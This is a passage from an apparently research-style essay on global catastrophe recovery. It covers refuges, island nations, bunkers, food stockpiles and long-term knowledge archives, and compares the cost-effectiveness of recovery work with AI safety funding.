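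He thought a refuge might need as few as 100 people. A group that small could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so he suggested filling the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they use. He repeated the proposal years later in a blog post, *Bizarre Accusations*.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubted that refuges add much. A refuge is useful only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilization recover in a way that people outside cannot. Some catastrophes would kill everyone in the refuge too. Most of the others would leave many survivors elsewhere, including farmers, submarine crews, and more than 100 peoples who live largely without outside contact. In those cases, the refuge's food and tools would be a tiny share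 of what was left in the world.

He also objected to relying on power laws. Rocks break before they can store enough energy for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6, and the 1960 Chilean earthquake, which was about that large, was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Nuclear and biological weapons have no such obvious limit, so this objection does not refute Hanson's argument about war.

A refuge adds little if the people outside it are likely to recover anyway. If u is the chance that they fail to recover, and w is the chance that the refuge succeeds if they do fail, then the refuge raises the chance of recovery by uw. Rodriguez's range for the chance of recovery implies that u is between 0.01% and 3%. If w is 20%, the refuge adds at most 0.6 percentage points. And w is probably low, because whatever stopped everyone else from recovering is likely to harm the refuge too.

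Beckstead is convincing about nuclear war and famine, which would leave many survivors in scattered places, but Hanson's case is stronger for an engineered pandemic. Beckstead allows that attackers could spread a pathogen from aircraft over isolated peoples, or design it to travel in animals. He also considers that modern science may have grown out of an unusual culture that isolated peoples do not share. If so, a refuge might contain the only survivors likely to rebuild advanced technology, even if others survived elsewhere. He thinks refuges might also help after a social collapse by keeping food, tools and skilled people together in one organised group.

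### Islands

An island nation can close its borders against a disease, and the surrounding sea keeps it warmer than the middle of a continent during a nuclear winter. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks in New Zealand, have ranked island nations as refuges from both. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland ranked highest for pandemics. For nuclear winter, they looked for islands that could feed themselves, then compared their energy supplies, manufacturing and other strengths. The same three did well, along with the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

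A country needs industry as well as food to help others rebuild. The Solomon Islands might survive a nuclear winter with little hunger, but they have hardly any industry.

New Zealand has more industry, and researchers have studied its weaknesses in detail. It does not currently grow enough frost-resistant crops to feed everyone after a nuclear war, though García Martínez and colleagues cite a study that found planting a larger area would be enough. Fuel for tractors is a bigger problem because New Zealand imports it. Farmers could run tractors on rapeseed oil and save fuel by growing wheat, which yields a lot of food per litre burned. Boyd and Wilson also worried about spare parts that nobody in the country makes. A water system or power station could stop working if it lacked a single imported part.

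*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* bases its argument on the number of islands instead of ranking them. The world has so many, in such different conditions, that one is likely to escape any particular disaster. Island refuges are a good way to reduce the risk of extinction but do little to shorten a delay to AI, because a few hundred people on a remote island would be as far from making chips as Hanson's hunter-gatherers.

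### Bunkers, submarines and remote bases

Bunkers protect well against blast and fallout, but most contain too little food for a nuclear winter. When Beckstead surveyed bunkers in about 2014, Switzerland had some 300,000 communal ones, enough for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. That food would run out more than a year before the coldest part of a nuclear winter. An American company, Vivos, planned to store a year of food in its private shelters, along with frozen sperm and eggs.

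*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* describes a refuge that needs nothing from the Earth's surface. Its inhabitants would make food chemically and carry away waste heat through pipes, ideally into running groundwater or ice. The refuge could outlast a long nuclear winter or an epidemic, but its inhabitants would have to make or store every spare part they needed for years.

Nuclear submarines are already hidden, sealed and self-powered. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) argues that they or vessels based on them would make cheap refuges, since they can supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years. Their weak point is food. American nuclear submarines typically carry more than 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. The United States had 59 of them in 2014, enough for several thousand people. Their reactor operators, electricians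 and mechanics would be valuable to any port that still had food, but a crew that landed on an empty coast would have to rely mostly on fishing.

Antarctic research stations are hard for a disease to reach, but they depend on supplies from outside. Covid-19 reached a Chilean base there in December 2020. A station might outlast a short epidemic, but it could not feed itself through a long one.

### Shelters against engineered pathogens

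A shelter against an engineered pathogen needs clean air more than thick walls. Fans push air in through fine filters and keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so that air leaks out rather than in. The inhabitants need enough food to last until the epidemic ends or someone develops a vaccine. If the pathogen persists in animals or soil, they must be able to go out in protective suits, grow food and return without contaminating the shelter.

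People must also be inside the shelter before the disease arrives. If an infected person can spread a virus for 40 days without symptoms, people who enter after the first reports could already be carrying it. One solution is to keep the shelter always occupied, change the crew every few months, and isolate each new crew for 60 days before it enters. A second shelter with a different schedule would guard against mistakes. A crew of 20 could run a vaccine laboratory but would be too small to rebuild anything alone, so its main value would be to help larger groups of survivors.

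Filters and suits could do more to prevent a delay if they protected the people who run power stations, water systems and farms. An extreme pandemic might stop industry partly because frightened workers stay at home. Giving those workers clean air at work and safe places to sleep could keep power and food supplies going, which might prevent a collapse.

### What a refuge needs to shorten the delay

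Preventing extinction and shortening a delay to AI require very different refuges. The table shows how long various groups of survivors would take to grow to a billion at 2% a year. As before, a billion is a rough benchmark for the population that a chip industry needs.

| Survivors | Number | Years to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|
| One refuge of the kind Hanson proposed | 100 | 815 |
| New Zealand | 5.3 million | 265 |
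| Brazil, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand | 290 million | 60 |

The last group would also have mines, steelworks, universities and large hydroelectric dams. If its members kept trading, Brazil could make machine parts for New Zealand in exchange for food. The group would still lack the suppliers that modern chip factories depend on, so it would benefit from storing older chip-making equipment and recruiting people who know how to repair it. A bunker could protect a few of these things, but they would be of little use without the surrounding economy.

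Food preparations would shorten the delay to transformative AI mainly by making economic collapse less likely. Suppose a large nuclear war has a 20% chance of causing a worldwide collapse, which would delay AI by 500 years, and that without a collapse the delay would be 40 years. Preparations that lower the chance of collapse to 15% would reduce the expected delay by 23 years (0.05 × 460). Cutting the period of food shortage from five years to two would reduce it by only three years. These numbers are invented, but preventing collapse will shorten the delay more than ending the shortage sooner whenever preparations make a real difference to the chance of collapse.

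Stockpiling food for the places that already make chips might do the most to limit delays to AI. Taiwan's 23 million people would need about 5 million tonnes of grain a year if they ate nothing else. At $300 a tonne, a year's supply would cost about $1.5 billion, plus storage and replacement. The stockpile would help AI development only if the chip factories escaped missile strikes, in which case it would give Taiwan time to arrange to trade chips and machinery for South American grain.

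### Preparations by 2026

Most work so far consists of plans and calculations. ALLFED and a Spanish-speaking partner organisation have written a plan for Argentina, and Boyd and colleagues have written recommendations for New Zealand that cover fuel, seed, machine parts and agreements with neighbouring countries. One researcher has called for similar preparations in Norway. García Martínez and colleagues found little or no preparation anywhere to replace a sudden loss of food production. Jehn says that a shortage of funding has slowed nuclear winter research, and that philanthropists paid for several of the studies that revived it.

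Businesses, for their own purposes, have built some of what survivors would need, including seaweed farms, greenhouses and factories that make vitamins by fermentation. Refuges built specifically for rebuilding civilization are much rarer. Jason Matheny, who argued for them in 2007, knew of none that was remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied, and Beckstead's survey did not find one either.

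Beckstead thought testing ways to scale up food production would do more for recovery than building refuges. García Martínez and colleagues propose several such tests, including converting a paper factory to make sugar and building a methane protein plant with crews working around the clock. If engineers could convert the factory within seven months, its sugar would be ready before food stocks ran out, even in the pessimistic case.

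## Preserving knowledge for survivors

Food and refuges could keep skilled people alive after a catastrophe, but each would know only part of what an industrial society needs, and they would die before a long recovery was complete. Their successors would have to rely on teaching and written records. The risk of losing knowledge is small for farming and basic industry but much greater for chips, AI and AI safety.

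| Knowledge | Who has it now | What could destroy it | Who could use it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and basic industry | Hundreds of millions of people, and libraries everywhere | Deaths on an enormous scale, then decades of neglect | Any community with a few people who can read |
| Making chips and AI | Specialists at a small number of companies | The deaths of those specialists, or the end of their companies | A country with heavy industry, reliable power and good chemists |
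| Making AI safe | Probably a few thousand researchers at most | The loss of those researchers and of the computers that store their work | People who can already build capable AI, or soon will |

### Farming and basic industry

The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts about 700,000 in countries that neither own nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. Books can last for centuries in dry conditions, and about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Many of these are probably school libraries with more novels than chemistry textbooks, and not all are in the dry parts of their countries. But if only one in a hundred were useful, survivors would still have 800.

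Survivors with a library would still need to know which techniques to learn first. Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, which Rodriguez summarises at length, arranges the basic techniques so that each one provides what the next one needs. Farmers can get potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones. Treating the bones with sulphuric acid first helps crops absorb the phosphorus. Miners have already taken most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur, so survivors would have to make the acid from pyrite (fool's gold), a common mineral. Potters can build a crude kiln from bricks baked over a wood fire, use it to bake better bricks, and build a hotter kiln from those.

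Written instructions seem to be enough for much of this. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. A series of seven books explains how, and other people have since done the same. Survivors would find it harder, because these hobbyists could buy food and had probably seen a lathe before.

People can lose useful techniques even when examples are all around them. Rodriguez mentions islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. Europeans mostly stopped making concrete after the fall of Rome and did not master it again until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Her answer is that modern people have books, which neither society had mastered. This isn't quite right about Rome, where the architect Vitruvius described how to mix lime with volcanic ash in a book that monks copied throughout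 the Middle Ages. Medieval builders probably lacked a state rich enough to pay for huge buildings and ship the ash. Survivors with a perfect library could likewise lack the wealth to use the techniques it describes.

### How storage fails

Nearly all AI research exists as digital files, which last only as long as someone maintains them. Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away when the drive has no power. Hard drives store bits magnetically and keep them for longer, but after decades of disuse their moving parts can seize.

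| Medium | Expected life | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flash drive without power | A few years | A working computer |
| Hard drive | Decades | A working computer, and perhaps a clean room for repairs |
| Backup tape | About 30 years | A matching tape drive and a computer |
| Acid-free paper | Centuries | Nothing |
| Microfilm | Centuries | Light and a magnifying lens |
| Etched metal | Centuries or more | A microscope, if the text is tiny |
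| Laser-written glass | 10,000 years, by its makers' estimate | A microscope with a camera, and special software |

A file can survive after every machine that could open it has failed. Computers age even when nobody uses them, because capacitors dry out and solder joints crack. Opening a file also requires the right operating system and drivers, and some programs will not start unless they can connect to the developer's server.

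A commenter on MacAskill's December 2025 draft was less worried about this, because copying a few gigabytes costs almost nothing and people can keep moving data to new devices before the old ones fail. This works as long as someone makes new devices. If nobody did, and a tenth of the remaining drives failed each year, about five of 1,000 copies would still work after 50 years and probably none after 100. Doubling the number of copies would delay these losses by less than seven years.

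Ordinary digital storage should be adequate after a war that spares some industrial countries, since their computers would still be running, but it would be nearly useless after a collapse that ended chip production everywhere for a century.

### Archives in 2026

The software company GitHub made the best-known archive for the distant future. On 2 February 2020 it copied every active public project on its website, and the Norwegian company Piql wrote the resulting 21 terabytes onto 186 reels of film. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, the reels are 250 metres deep in a former coal mine on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago that an international treaty keeps demilitarised. The frozen ground keeps the reels cold without electricity.

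The film was officially rated to last 500 years, according to Hackaday's *Why Did GitHub Ship All Our Software Off to the Arctic* (2020). Piql's own simulated ageing tests gave up to 1,000 years, according to New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive*, and the archive's operators now advertise 2,000 in Arctic World Archive's *Preserve your legacy*. Even 500 years would cover much of the 150 to 1,000 years that survivors might need if industry disappeared everywhere.

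Reading the film would be harder than preserving it, because GitHub compressed most of the data and stored it as patterns like QR codes. Every reel begins with a plain guide in five languages. IFLScience's *An Apocalypse-Proof Arctic Vault Has Just Received 21 Trillion Bytes of Code* quotes GitHub's warning in the guide that decoding the data without computers would be "very tedious and difficult". Someone who decoded one bit a second, day and night, would need three months for a one-megabyte program and about five million years for the whole archive.

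In 2022 GitHub added a more useful collection, the Tech Tree. It consists mostly of ordinary readable text about computers and the technologies behind them, and includes the text of Wikipedia in five languages, according to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*. But nearly all of the works already existed and were written for readers in an industrial society. GitHub called the first version "not so much a guide as a collection of resources", in a passage reproduced in Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree*.

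The idea came from the Long Now Foundation's Manual for Civilization, according to Changelog's *GitHub Arctic Code Vault's guide to the Tech Tree*. The Manual is a library of printed books that the foundation considers useful for sustaining or rebuilding civilization. Anyone who can read can use them, but the foundation keeps them in San Francisco, where they would be at risk in a nuclear war. The foundation has also etched about 13,000 pages onto a small nickel disc, readable through a microscope. Those pages mainly record the world's languages, so they would be more useful to survivors for understanding other archives than for building things.

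The archive in the Svalbard mine is still accepting material. An independent foundation has run it since 2025, according to La Opinión's *El Ártico guarda la memoria digital de la humanidad* (2026). Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard* (2026) reports that the archive received its largest delivery so far on 28 February 2026, from more than 25 organisations. In Antena3.ro's *35 de țări și-au trimis memoria în Arctica* (2026), the founders say that they hold over 130 deposits from 35 countries and that depositors choose what to send. The result is a good record of human culture, including Vatican manuscripts and satellite photographs, but nobody has checked whether it contains what a survivor would need to make steel.

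Svalbard is also far from the likely survivors. It is more than 13,000 kilometres from Buenos Aires, and people without ocean-going ships could not reach it. However, GitHub also put a smaller selection of its code in three libraries on three continents.

Microsoft has worked on storing data in glass instead of film. A laser makes tiny marks in hundreds of layers inside the glass, and a microscope with a camera reads them. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* reports that the method now works in borosilicate glass, the inexpensive kind used in oven doors. A square about 12 centimetres across and 2 millimetres thick can hold 4.84 terabytes, so five squares could hold all of GitHub's data. One square would take nearly a week to fill at the reported writing speed.

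The 10,000-year estimate comes from accelerated ageing tests, and Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) notes that the estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. Reading the glass requires a machine-learning program to interpret the images, a serious obstacle for people who have lost their computers. GitHub (2020) had 6,000 popular projects written onto an earlier version made of quartz. Microsoft now describes the research phase as complete but mentions only demonstrations, not a product that an archive could buy.

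### What documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is a bigger problem for chip-making than the choice of storage medium. Experts can write some of it down, but Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi acknowledge that the rest may be impossible to put into words (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make them. They summarised the evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb*. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full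 support, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

Both countries also had to produce plutonium, one amid the ruins of a war and the other with much less money than the Americans had. Nobody knows how long they would have taken without any documents, which may have saved them years. But even with a good description and excellent scientists, the work was not quick. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude bomb fairly fast. Survivors could likewise make crude chips much sooner than advanced ones.

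Some scholars of disarmament hope for this kind of forgetting. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in its account of how to make disarmament hard to reverse. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, from Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes a warning that a former nuclear power could find weapon design "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

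The United States once lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1989. When the government wanted more about a decade later, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the people who had done the work were gone. The new batches failed. Engineers eventually discovered that the material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that modern purification removed this impurity. The original producers had not known it was essential, so interviewing them would not have revealed the problem. An archive for chip-makers should therefore keep chemical samples and years of measurements along with the recipes.

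Skills may also need a minimum number of people to keep them going. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary by an amount β, and a few surpass their teacher. Average skill then changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

If α is 7 times β, a community needs about 600 learners to avoid losing the skill. If the skill is harder to copy, so that α is 10 times β, the community needs about 12,000.

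Henrich used this model to explain why people in Tasmania had simpler tools than mainland Australians. Rising seas had cut the island off more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand, and archaeologists have found that its people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Critics reply that Tasmanians may have had better things to eat than fish, and that among hunter-gatherers, climate and the risk of going hungry explain the variety of tools better than population size does. The model also assumes that everyone learns by imitation. People can learn farming from books too, so the assumption holds less well for farming than for skills that books describe badly.

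The best way to preserve chipmaking is probably to have a second group of people practise it somewhere else. A company that closes an old production line could give the machines to an Australian or Brazilian university, along with the settings, fault records and spare parts, and pay some of its retiring engineers to teach there for a few years. Chips from the 1990s would be better to teach than today's, since survivors would have to start with something like them. Companies would also be more willing to share methods that no longer earn them much.

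Safety researchers could preserve some of what they know by writing down their failed experiments, including the ones too dull to publish.

### Language models that run without the internet

A downloaded AI model can answer questions that no manual covers, such as what to use when a particular acid or spare part is missing. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. One with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a server that draws several kilowatts. An old windmill that researchers fitted with a generator produced an average of 5.7 kilowatts, enough for one such server or more than a hundred laptops.

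The main weakness of a stored model is that it can make mistakes that sound right. If a model is correct about each step of a procedure 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all of a 20-step procedure right only 67% of the time. People can test and correct a printed procedure before a catastrophe, but they can't do this for every answer a model might give. Storing the model with a library helps, because the model can find the relevant pages for the user to check.

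There is little evidence about how much a model would help someone working with their hands. Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, but both groups had the internet. A test closer to survivors' conditions would cut off the internet and give one group manuals, another a laptop with a model, and a third both, then compare how many people in each group could make quicklime, soap and a working generator.

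Hardware limits how long survivors could use offline models. Laptops might last 10 or 15 years, or somewhat longer if people kept spare ones cold and dry. Writing model weights onto glass would not help anyone until survivors had rebuilt the computer industry. Offline models would therefore be most useful in the first decade, when survivors would be struggling to keep power stations and farms going. People could also use the models then to draft manuals for local conditions, and could test the instructions and print the ones that work.

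### Which AI knowledge to keep

MacAskill proposes recording the main findings of AI safety research, along with general science, on paper, microfilm or etched metal, and storing copies in several places. He has also suggested keeping copies of AI systems that have proved safe, though he admits this would be technically difficult. In reply to a reader, he said that printing and archiving safety papers could be very good value because it would cost so little.

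Another reader doubted that preservation would make much difference. He expected survivors to recover within about a century, with plenty of books and some working hard drives, and found it hard to imagine civilization failing because it lacked today's insights. He is probably right about civilization in general, but there is less reason for optimism about safety research. Few of its findings are in books, and a recovering society could do without them until it built AI.

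The more serious objection is that an archive could make a later attempt at AI more dangerous. Safety papers describe how people train AI systems, so they could help survivors build AI before learning to control it. Suppose that once survivors have chips again, they would need 30 years to build dangerous AI and 40 years to learn to make it safe, a gap of 10 years. An archive of everything might save 20 years on building AI and 15 on safety, which would widen the gap to 15 years. An archive limited to safety might save 5 years on building and 15 on safety, which would close it. These numbers are invented, but an archive narrows the gap only if it saves more time on safety than on building AI.

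The calculation leaves out the safety experiments that survivors could start sooner if they had capable AI sooner. Because of those experiments, an archive of everything might be the safer choice for cautious survivors with no close rivals, but it would be a bad choice for survivors in an arms race.

Leaving out AI methods would also achieve less than it seems, because other people have already preserved some of them. GitHub's vault contains much of the software that researchers used to train neural networks in early 2020. It has hardly any trained models, since GitHub left out most large binary files, and it is too old to include most research on controlling large language models. Survivors who decoded the vault's film would learn a good deal about building AI but very little about making it safe. This is a good reason to archive safety findings, even for people who wish nobody had archived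 AI software.

| Material | Main effect on survivors | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of how AI systems misled or harmed people | They recognise the dangers earlier | Print it in plain language |
| Safety tests and methods, including failures | They repeat fewer mistakes | Keep it, with only as much about training as readers need |
| Histories of how companies and governments raced | They have a chance to agree on rules first | Print it in plain language |
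| Detailed instructions for training the best models | They build AI sooner | Leave it out |
| Weights of capable models | They get expert help while computers last | Keep copies for short setbacks, but not on glass or metal |

The medium also affects when survivors can use the information. They could read a printed warning centuries before they had computers, while there was still time to make laws and treaties. Encoded film would be unreadable until they had computers, and by then they might already be rushing to build AI. One drawback of a warning is that ambitious rulers could learn from it how powerful AI could be, but they would probably learn that from memories and ruins anyway.

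### A small archive

A useful archive could be kept on microfiche and paper, without a mine or a laser. It could hold 200 manuals and textbooks of about 400 pages each, 300 safety papers of about 30 pages each, and a new 1,000-page introduction to AI and its dangers for readers who have never seen a computer. That makes 90,000 pages. A sheet of microfiche, a postcard-sized piece of flat microfilm, holds about 98 pages, so everything would fit on about 920 sheets. The introduction and the ten most basic manuals, 5,000 pages in all, would also be printed on acid-free paper.

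Twenty libraries would each get a full set. Most should be in farming regions of countries such as Argentina, Uruguay, Australia and New Zealand, where survivors are likely to be. The prices are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, choosing and editing | Three people for two years at $100,000 a year | $600,000 |
| Filming | 90,000 pages at $0.20 | $18,000 |
| Microfiche copies | 20 sets of 920 sheets at $2 | $36,800 |
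| Printed volumes | 20 sets of 5,000 pages at $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Lenses, boxes and delivery | $1,000 a set | $20,000 |
| Storage and inspection | $500 a set each year for 20 years | $200,000 |

The total is about $885,000, more than two thirds of it for writing and editing. Publishers might charge for permission to copy modern textbooks, but older textbooks cover much of basic industry and are out of copyright. An extra copy in Svalbard would cost little, since the founders told Antena3.ro that their prices start at a one-time payment of 139 euros and rise with the amount of data.

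If each set has a 20% chance of lasting 200 years and reaching someone who can use it, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five sets and 99% with twenty. These percentages hold only if the sets are in different countries and kinds of building, because a single war or a common fault in the film could otherwise ruin them all.

An archive is also useful only if people remember that it exists. GitHub put its film in a decorated steel vault after an adviser from the Long Now Foundation warned that an archive nobody finds beautiful is doomed. Books on an open shelf in a town library have a simpler advantage because farmers and mechanics can use them every year and replace worn pages.

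## How much to spend on recovery when AI may come early or late

A donor who wants to reduce existential risk can pay for AI safety research, or for the food tests, refuges and archives that would help survivors recover from a catastrophe. The later AI comes, the more likely it is that recovery work will be needed. On most assumptions, AI safety should get much more money in total. But recovery has so few funders that the next few million dollars might do as much good there as in AI safety.

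### The case for hedging

If transformative AI may be decades away, it seems reasonable to spend some money on work that is useful only in that case. Ord makes a general argument of this kind in the essay Forethought published in March 2026. He thinks his forecast, with its median of 2038 and 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, is too broad to plan around a single date. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. A book takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect, so the risk of being too late reduces its expected value by only about a fifth.

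Ord's examples of slow work are founding research fields and organisations, writing books and training students. He does not extend his argument to refuges. A new research field is useful whenever AI arrives late, but a refuge is useful only if there is also a catastrophe. With the hazard rate used earlier, his forecast implies about a 5.5% chance that a setback comes before AI and survivors need the refuge.

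Some of Ord's examples also grow by themselves. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Stored grain doesn't grow this way. Research on resilient foods is closer to Ord's examples, because each trained researcher can train others.

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive doesn't by itself justify splitting the money. A donor who cares only about expected benefit should put each dollar where it does the most good, and should split a budget only because returns fall as a field gets more money.

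### The case for concentrating on early AI

If AI comes early, the world will be less prepared for it, and each safety researcher will be a larger part of the total effort. Ord accepts this and says that the extra value of working on a neglected problem now sometimes outweighs the risk that slow work comes too late. Safety researchers also have unusual influence now because many of them work at or with the leading AI companies. They would probably lose some of that influence if governments or Chinese companies took over AI development.

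However, the value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two researchers compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. Both thought the future would go best if this happened in 2035, because institutions would have more time to prepare than with 2027, and authoritarian governments would have less time to catch up than with 2045. One estimated that preventing a takeover is worth 29% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, and the other estimated 54% more. They thought experienced researchers could make up for this difference by reducing the risk more if the date is 2027. But they advised funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a year or two.

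This is an argument for slower work on AI, but only a weak one for refuges. Although the same researchers allowed for more wars and pandemics during a longer wait, moving AI's arrival from 2027 to 2045 added only 2 or 3 percentage points to the losses they expected from such catastrophes.

### What a percentage point is worth

The earlier formula for a setback before the first attempt at AI lets us compare work on recovery with work on AI risk. Let s be the chance of a setback, r the chance of recovery, and p and p2 the risks of the first and later attempts. Raising r by one percentage point lowers total existential risk by s(1 − p2) points, while lowering p by one point lowers it by 1 − s points. If s is 5% and p2 is 10%, these reductions are 0.045 and 0.95 points. Recovery work is therefore as cost-effective as work on AI risk only if raising r by a point costs about 1/21 as much as lowering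 p by a point.

The table shows how many times cheaper they must be on other assumptions.

| Risk of the later attempt (p2) | s = 1% | s = 5% | s = 10% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 21 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 141 | 27 | 13 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 198 | 38 | 18 | 8 |

With a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, s is about 1% for someone who expects AI in five years and about 9% for someone who expects it in fifty. Revising one's AI timeline can therefore make a tenfold difference, much more than revising one's estimate of p2.

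Recovery work also has less potential to reduce risk than AI safety work. If Rodriguez's range for r is right, recovery work can improve r by at most three percentage points. That would lower total risk by 0.135 points, as much as AI safety researchers would by cutting p from 10% to about 9.86%.

The formula leaves out the value of saving people from famine and any benefits unrelated to AI. For example, a tested way of making sugar from wood could save lives after a volcanic eruption, even if nobody ever built transformative AI.

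### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) estimated how much more cheaply food research might protect the long-term future than AI safety research would. They based one version of their model mainly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and another on Sandberg's own estimates. The main averages for nuclear war were as follows:

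| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia | 0.6% a year | 0.5% a year |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would avert | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| How long the preparation stays useful | 20 years | 75 years |

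Multiplying the averages gives a rough benefit of 0.6% × 20 × 42% × 30%, or about 1.5% of humanity's potential, in the survey version and about 0.5% in Sandberg's. The model itself draws each input from a range of values, using up to 32,000 combinations. It also includes smaller shocks that cut world harvests by about 10%. These shocks matter about as much as nuclear war in the survey version and hardly at all in Sandberg's.

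The model assumes that AI safety has about 500 researchers and that doubling their work would avert 3% of AI catastrophes. An extra researcher costs $6 million over a career and eventually brings in 1.3 others. The comparison is with the next dollar spent on AI safety after the field has received $3 billion.

| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety (98% confidence) | 100 times (99%) |
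| Average over $100 million | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The percentages are the model's estimates of the probability that food research is the better use of money. Its advantage shrinks further down the table because the researchers assumed that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

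The inputs are weak, since only 8 of the 32 people surveyed responded, and two of those had co-written the paper. Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, made this point when he reviewed *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal. He added that Sandberg's version is in effect a survey of one person, and objected that the model does not discount benefits in the distant future. He also found it absurd on its face that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the harm from a nuclear war. The authors conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low.

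Bates mainly objected to comparing resilient foods with AI safety. If the model underrates AI safety, even a mediocre food programme will look excellent beside it, so he wanted a comparison with doing nothing. He thought it would be premature to move money from AI safety based on this paper. The authors replied that they wanted more money for resilient foods, not less for AI safety. Two other reviewers scored the paper 80 and 65 out of 100, while Bates gave it 40.

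The 42% is the hardest number to believe. In the earlier formula, with r at 97% and both p and p2 at 10%, a setback causes a loss of 2.7 percentage points. If all the losses in the survey version were scaled down by the ratio of 2.7 to 42, food research's average advantage over AI safety would fall from 20 times to about 1.3 times, and the 100-millionth dollar spent on it would do less good than a dollar spent on AI safety. Sandberg's 7% is easier to defend. The formula gives 12.4 points if the later attempt at AI is twice as risky as the first, and it ignores lasting damage that survivors might suffer.

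The model also treats nuclear war and AI as independent, as Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that a war never delays AI and that the preparations stay useful for just as long if AI arrives sooner. If the average wait for AI is 12 years, Sandberg's 75 years of usefulness shrink to about a sixth of that, and his tenfold advantage falls to less than twofold.

An independent estimate is much less favourable to food research. Marie Buhl of the research organisation Rethink Priorities studied a project to show that factories could scale up food production quickly. She estimated that it would cost $260 million per 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. That is $2.6 million per one-in-a-million reduction. The median for AI safety in Denkenberger's own model is $2.5 million, so food research and AI safety would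 be about equally cost-effective.

Denkenberger thinks smaller projects, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter, would do better than the one Buhl studied. He accepts that shorter AI timelines leave fewer years in which food preparations could matter. But he argues that the annual risk of war and engineered pandemics has risen, and that AI safety is now on course to receive far more than $3 billion, which lowers the value of each additional dollar. He thinks the comparison has changed little since 2021.

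In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, the same group (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues) had only 50% to 88% confidence that roughly the 40-millionth dollar spent preparing for such a loss would do more good than a dollar spent on AI safety. They concluded that AI safety is more important and should get more money in total. There is therefore a fairly good case for spending the first few tens of millions of dollars on preparation, but a poor one for spending hundreds of millions unless one accepts something like the 42%.

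Donors who care mainly about people alive today have a different reason to fund food research. The 2022 paper cites a cost of $0.20 to $400 for each expected life saved in 10% harvest failures, and its own estimate for AI safety is $16 to $12,000. Bates doubted the reasoning behind the food figure, arguing that if resilient foods were cheap enough for poor people to buy during a shortage, companies could make a lot of money from them and might develop them without charity.

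### Preventing a catastrophe or recovering from one

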